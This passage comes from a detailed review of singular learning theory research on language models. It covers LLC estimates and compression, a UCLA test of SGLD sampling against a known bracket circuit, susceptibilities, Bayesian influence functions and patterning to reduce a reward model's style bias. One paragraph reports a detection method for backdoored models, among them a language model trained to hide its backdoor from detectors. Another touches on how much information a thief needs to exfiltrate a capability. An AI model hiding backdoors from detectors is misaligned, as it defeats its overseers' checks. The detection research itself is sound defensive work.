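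This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the study stops at step 90,000 because later checkpoints seemed unstable. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the researchers fitted the number of values itself. Most importantly, both quantities rise during training, and any two smoothly rising quantities could give a high R². The curves look much the same with training steps in place of the LLC.

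Other ways of degrading the models gave mixed results:

- When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model.
- Random noise in proportion to each weight largely gave the expected result. With equal noise on every weight the picture was less clear.
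- Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

The paper draws no conclusion about theft, but Urdshals and colleagues say that future work could establish how much information a thief would need to transmit a particular capability. Their theory covers the loss on pretraining text and does not explain abilities from later fine-tuning. They also note that models use much of their capacity to memorize text, so a thief who wanted only one ability might be able to compress a model much further than the overall loss suggests.

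### Singular psychometrics

The other AISI project, also due in April 2025, was meant to distinguish memorized test answers from generalization. Timaeus hoped the two would differ in LLC, since memorized answers should take more information to store than a general method.

A public code repository cites a work called "Psychometrics for Pythia", but no paper by that name appears to have been published as of December 2026, so the project's outcome is unknown.

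Earlier results suggest that the task is harder than the basic idea implies. In Carroll and colleagues' regression experiments, memorizing had a higher LLC than the general method only when there were many tasks to memorize. A short test may be more like having few tasks, in which case a low LLC alone would not show that a model had generalized.

### A test against a known circuit

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published a more demanding check. They first used other methods to find which parts of a pretrained model perform a task, then tested whether the geometry indicated the same parts at the same times. They measured all 144 components of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints. The components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks that process each position of a text separately.

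The task was to close nested brackets of four types. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so a program can solve the task by keeping a list of open brackets, and the researchers know what that list should contain at every point. By the end of training, Pythia-1B predicts the right closing bracket only 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too.

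Ji and colleagues identified the circuit without using geometry, by switching components off, restoring them one by one, and tracing what each passed on to the others. They found 26 components in five stages, which encode the brackets, update the list, look up the required type, convert it to a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. To confirm the result, they took the outputs of the components that write to the list and removed the directions that carry it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 60%.

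#### How far the sampler travels

The researchers also ran plain SGLD on every component and found that it did not stay near the trained model. In 24 cases they examined closely, the sampler typically moved the weights by 4.8 times their usual size. With the default settings of Timaeus's software, the figure was 3.0 or 6.9, depending on the step size. No chain under any of these settings ended in the region where the model still made nearly the same predictions.

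In their main set of runs, sampling around the whole model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 expected from guessing at random among the 50,304 entries in the model's vocabulary. With the default settings and the smaller step size, the loss instead fell below its starting value, because the sampler was in effect training the model on a small set of bracket strings. Most of the LLC estimates in those runs were negative.

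A stronger pull toward the trained weights does not solve the problem. Keeping the weights within about 5% of their usual size takes a γ of about 700,000, compared with a default of 100. At that strength the loss has almost no influence on where the sampler goes, so it in effect samples from the prior, the cloud of random points that the pull and the noise would produce on any data. The average loss over this cloud reflects the curvature near the trained weights, but it no longer measures how many directions the data constrain, which is what the LLC is meant to measure.

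This is a serious objection, although Ji and colleagues did not test the sampler Timaeus recommends for large models. Their runs did not use RMSProp, and they sampled on a narrow set of data. Still, the compression study may have the same problem. With only a pull of γ = 300 acting on it, each weight would move by about 1/√300, or 0.058. In the UCLA runs, the expected movement for an attention head was 0.063.

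#### What the geometry tracked

Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their main measurements to the region where predictions barely change. They also replaced the ordinary loss with the difference between the altered model's predictions and the checkpoint's. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, even during training, which removes one of the gaps in the small-model experiments.

Inside this region the loss is almost exactly a parabola, so the researchers could calculate the LLC estimate from curvature without sampling. The estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures in all directions when nβ is low relative to γ, and counts the directions in which the loss rises noticeably when nβ is high. In theory the count should level off at the LLC. In Pythia-1B it did not level off, and around the setting used for the main comparison the estimate roughly quadrupled with every tenfold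 increase in nβ/γ. No single number over the range tested stands out as a component's LLC.

Ji and colleagues mainly compared geometry with causal effect, meaning how much the model's predictions change when a component is switched off. For each component, they calculated the rank correlation between the changes in geometry from one checkpoint to the next and the changes in causal effect, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. As a control, they replaced the component's own effect with the median effect of all components.

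| Measure of a component's geometry | Median correlation with its own effect | With the median effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of curvatures | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The headline correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation. But the control gave almost the same value, so most of the agreement comes from a model-wide trend. Such a measurement could show that the model was changing, but not where.

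The other two measures are more specific to each component, but neither fully resolves the problems with the method. Testing sensitivity to scaling a component's output is close to switching the component off on a small scale, so a correlation of 0.97 is unsurprising. The count is the closest of the three to what the LLC should be, but its correlation was 0.47 for components outside the bracket circuit and only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components become more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't increase the count.

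The eight heads in the first layer can compensate for one another, so switching them all off does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Their summed curvatures correlated with that sum (0.71) but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03).

At the final checkpoint, the researchers also sampled within a narrow range using a more careful algorithm that corrects its own errors. The resulting estimates ranked the components in much the same order as switching them off did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in ordinary text, though that test had just 177 closing brackets and nobody had identified the circuit for such text. Using a different measure of distance between parameter settings raised the two correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. The exact LLC would not depend on the distance measure, but practical estimates clearly do. The study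 covers one model and one artificial task.

#### Compression as a reply

The compression result is the best available answer to the UCLA objection. If large-scale sampling produced only noise, we would not expect its estimates to rise steadily with the number of values a model needs. Rounding the weights until the loss increases by 0.5 also takes the model well outside the region that Ji and colleagues allow, where the limit is 0.1. A sampler that travels far may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much change to its weights a model can withstand. The UCLA data partly support this. The wide-ranging SGLD estimates followed the model's gradual learning of how far back the last open bracket was, with a correlation of 0.46, but for changes between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was only 0.02.

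Both results are compatible with a sampler that detects broad trends in a large model but not when or where a particular mechanism forms. The compression study cannot show whether the sampler has this limit, because it compares whole models and has the same problem of shared trends.

### Model sizes reached

Timaeus's target for 2025 was models with tens of billions of parameters, possibly hundreds of billions. The largest model in the compression study has 6.9 billion. According to Ji and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the largest model studied with these or related sampling methods is a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers) with 9 billion parameters, in a paper from September 2026.

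## Tests that trace or change training data

The plans in "Timaeus in 2024" for "reading" structure in networks and "writing" it through training data both rely on the susceptibility, which measures how strongly a trained network responds to a small change in the training data. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field.

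### A derivative from four samples

Let φ be an observable, meaning any number that researchers can compute from a network's parameters, such as its loss on some test questions. The average of φ over the local posterior depends on the training data, because the data determine which parameter settings have low loss. Now replace a small fraction h of the data with data of another kind. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, prove that

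χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is a setting's loss on the new kind of data minus its loss on the original data. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

The formula predicts the effect of changing the data using only samples from the posterior for the original data. This works because the change keeps the same parameter settings and multiplies the probability of each by a factor proportional to exp(−nβ·h·ΔL), so settings that do badly on the new data become less probable. The average of φ falls if those settings also tend to have a high φ, and stays the same if φ is unrelated to ΔL.

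Suppose a sampler has drawn four settings, nβ is 100, and 1% of the data changes. Then nβ·h is 1.

| Setting | φ | ΔL | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.3 | 25% | 33% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 25% | 22% |
| C | 0.3 | −0.1 | 25% | 27% |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 25% | 18% |

With the new weights, the average of φ falls from 0.25 to about 0.23. The formula predicts the same fall from the first three columns. The average of ΔL is zero, so the covariance is the average of φ·ΔL, or 0.02, and the predicted fall is 0.02. The prediction is less accurate for larger changes. If 10% of the data changed, the formula would predict a fall of 0.2, but the actual fall would be about 0.12.

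### Reading structure from susceptibilities

The paper by Baker and colleagues appeared in April 2025, as planned. They used the 3-million-parameter language model from the earlier experiments on developmental stages. For each of its 16 attention heads, the observable is the rise in loss when only that head's parameters vary. The susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which the head's refined LLC changes with the data. The change in data is extra weight on a single token in its context, which gives a "per-token susceptibility" for each combination of head and token.

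The researchers subtract each head's average before interpreting the signs. A negative value then means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely. This suggests that the head helps to predict the token, which they call expression. A positive value means that such changes tend to make the token more likely. This suggests that the head normally makes the token less likely, which they call suppression.

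They then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. The first component accounts for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. All heads respond alike in this component, which mostly distinguishes the beginnings of words from their ends. The second component accounts for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separates the induction circuit from the other heads, including the multigram heads in the second layer. The heads in the circuit tend to express repeated sequences, while the others tend to suppress them.

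The separation is small compared with what all the heads have in common, but it appeared in all four training runs the researchers examined. They already knew which heads belonged to the circuit, so the result only confirms a known structure. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the tokens' losses or with the effect of switching heads off. The method therefore adds information to these older measures, but those measures can't be used to confirm its individual values.

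Gordon, Baker and colleagues extended this work to Pythia-14M in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) by sorting susceptibilities into clusters. Wang and Murfet report in *Patterning* (2026) that half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. The two methods work very differently, so the overlap is some evidence that both detect real structure. The unmatched clusters could be noise or structure that autoencoders miss.

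### Tracing behaviour to training examples

If φ is the loss on a test example and the change in data is extra weight on one training example, the same reasoning gives the Bayesian influence function (BIF). It equals minus the covariance of the two examples' losses over the local posterior. A negative value means training more on one example should lower the loss on the other.

Statisticians have long estimated such effects with classical influence functions:

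influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇φ and ∇ℓ are the slopes of the observable and of the training example's loss with respect to the parameters, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For neural networks, the inverse H⁻¹ often does not exist. In the toy loss (u + v)², for instance, all four entries of H are 2, so H cannot be inverted. Researchers therefore add a small term to H and approximate the inverse. EK-FAC, one of the best such methods, does this layer by layer.

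In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) use sampling to avoid the inverse. They tested the BIF by retraining an image classifier on many random subsets of its data and correlating the predicted losses with the actual ones. The BIF did about as well as EK-FAC, with a slight advantage on smaller datasets, and both did better than two simpler methods. When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, however, the BIF did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

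Which method is faster depends on model size. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifier, which has some 2 million parameters. On the largest Pythia models tested, the BIF was about 100 times faster, because EK-FAC must first approximate the Hessian, which is slow. This comparison used only 18 queries, which favours the BIF, since EK-FAC does that step only once, however many queries there are. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so Kreer and colleagues could not check the accuracy of the faster estimates. A clearer advantage of the BIF is that it gives influences between individual tokens at the same time. In Pythia-2.8B it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

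#### Influence that changes during training

Classical influence functions assign each example a fixed score. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that this cannot be right if networks learn in stages. Suppose the posterior is moving from one solution to another, with probability π still on the old one. The covariance of two examples' losses then includes the extra term

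π(1 − π) · (difference in the first example's loss) · (difference in the second example's loss)

where both differences are between the old solution and the new. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the two solutions are equally likely and only 0.09 when the odds are nine to one. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and it can also change sign.

Lee and colleagues found both effects in a small network that learns to classify living things. Training on "dog" helps the network with "sparrow" while it is learning to tell animals from plants, but hurts later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. Leaving an example out briefly had the largest effect when its measured influence peaked.

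In Pythia models, the influence between tokens in repeated sequences began to strengthen around step 128, peaked after about 30,000 steps and then declined. This roughly agrees with earlier findings on when these models learn induction. In a smaller language model, the researchers gave extra weight to repeated sequences just as the induction circuit began to form, which sped up its formation significantly more than doing so earlier. This experiment is stronger evidence than the Pythia measurements because it tests whether the timing matters. The theory behind it applies only loosely, since the derivation assumes a posterior split between two solutions, whereas the sampler samples around a single checkpoint.

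#### Use by other researchers

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), from the University of Melbourne, uses the BIF to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The method flags an input if its loss varies independently of the losses on a small set of trusted inputs as the model's parameters change. On a benchmark of backdoored image models, it scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the next best method scored 0.83. It also worked on a language model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine internal activity. The project was not Timaeus's own, but one of the BIF's developers gave feedback on it.

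### Choosing data to produce a structure

In January 2026 Wang and Murfet reversed the calculation. With several observables and many possible changes to the data, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ. Leaving out constant factors, the changes in the observables' averages are dμ = χ dh, where dh lists the changes to the data. If the researchers instead start from a wanted dμ, they can solve for the data:

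dh = χ†dμ

The pseudoinverse χ† gives the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted effect, or the closest approximation if no change produces it exactly. Suppose there is one observable and two training examples, with susceptibilities 3 and 4. To raise the observable by 1, the formula increases the examples' weights by 0.12 and 0.16, because 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. Wang and Murfet call the method patterning.

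Their first target was the induction circuit. They used the second principal component to pick out tokens in repeated sequences, multiplied those tokens' weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models for each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and became stronger. Models with the fourfold weight often had three induction heads, while the unmodified ones usually had one and sometimes two. A model can be expected to learn less copying when copying does not lower its loss, so the more important result is that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens.

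The other experiment is closer to the alignment problem because it involves two algorithms that behave identically on the training data. A model must classify strings of brackets as correct or incorrect. It can check whether the brackets nest properly, or only whether there are as many opening as closing ones. The training data leave out strings such as ")(", for which the two algorithms give different answers. Since both algorithms reach zero loss, the free-energy rule favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for strings that would raise the LLC of one algorithm more than that of the other, and added similar strings to the data.

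They trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on the omitted strings, where a nesting model scores near 1 and a counting model near 0.

| Training data | Mean score on omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With added "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With added "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", eliminated the nesting solution in all 100 models. As predicted, they had raised its LLC and left that of the counting solution nearly unchanged. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and that of nesting much more. The models therefore shifted in the intended direction, though for a different reason than planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes small changes. Removing the nesting rule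 was also much easier than instilling it.

### Removing a bias from a reward model

The first practical test came from Resolution in September 2026. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, on 74,508 pairs of answers. A reward model learns from such pairs to give a higher score to the answer people prefer. These models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers.

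They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which offers a right and a wrong answer to each question in three styles, from short to long with formatting. An item is easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, hard if the wrong one does, and normal if the styles match. The observables were the model's losses on the three groups, and the target was (2, −1, −2). It asked for a higher loss on easy items and a lower loss on the other two groups. Each training pair j then received the weight

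ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ†dμ)ⱼ

with the strength α set to 250, and the researchers retrained the model on the reweighted data. A second version used 15 observables, with separate losses for five kinds of question.

| Accuracy (%), mean of five runs | Original | 3 observables | 15 observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
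| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard items and fell by 14.0 on easy ones, and the overall change is within the margin of error. The loss on easy items may not be a defect, since a model that got them right because of their style should do worse once it ignores style. But accuracy on normal items, where style gives no hint, fell by 1.5 points, so the model did not get better at judging content.

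The averages also hide large differences between kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Easy items, before and after (%) | Hard items, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1 → 92.8 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3 → 52.2 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

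The bias almost disappeared in chat but did not change in code. It reversed for harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, which is often short.

#### Tracing the side effect

Wang and colleagues traced the reversal to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of the 2,112 had negative weights. The researchers apply a negative weight by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, so they had trained the model to prefer some of the refusals. When they reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the 44-point drop on easy items of this kind shrank to 13 points, and the overall gain on hard items remained. This is good evidence that the weights can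 help explain a failure. An ordinary retraining experiment would not have identified these pairs, which make up 3% of the data.

#### One benchmark as target and test

The version with 15 observables almost eliminated the same drop and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. But it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different questions, while the simpler version lost 1.4. The finer target may have fitted the data more closely to RM-Bench and so worsened judgement elsewhere.

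The researchers used losses on RM-Bench to set the training weights, and RM-Bench was also the main test. They chose the target and the strength after trying several on it and consulting RewardBench 2, so neither benchmark is a true held-out test. The experiment shows that patterning can move a large model's scores in a specified direction. It is much weaker evidence that the model would be less biased on new questions. Nobody has yet trained a language model against the new reward model to see whether this makes the language model's answers less wordy.

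The gain is comparable to that of SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model. On other models, SteerRM's best published gain on hard items is 10.3 points, or 13.2 when its developers used RM-Bench samples to find the features. SteerRM needs no training, while patterning took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips to estimate the susceptibilities, plus a full retraining for each target. Better data can also achieve much more, as a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a set of 40 million pairs, gets 93.5% of the hard items right.

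The amount of computation matters less if the weights work for other models. Wang and colleagues used the three-observable weights to train three more reward models without computing any new susceptibilities. Accuracy on hard items rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. So developers may be able to compute weights on a small model and use them to train a larger one from the same family.

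#### Reweighting or rewriting

The changes to the data were far larger than the formula assumes. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory provides only a direction, and that its success with changes this large is an empirical finding. The doubts about sampling apply here too, although retraining tests the resulting weights directly.

The reward-model experiment also does not separate the effect of reweighting pairs from that of swapping their answers, which changes what a pair teaches. The three-observable version swapped the answers in 5.3% of pairs and the other version in 18.1%. A study from Peking University suggests that the difference between reweighting and changing answers could be important. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most influence on whether a model admits that it cannot answer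 a question. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting their answers changed the behaviour strongly and in the intended direction. Luo and colleagues did not test patterning, which adjusts the weights of all examples together.
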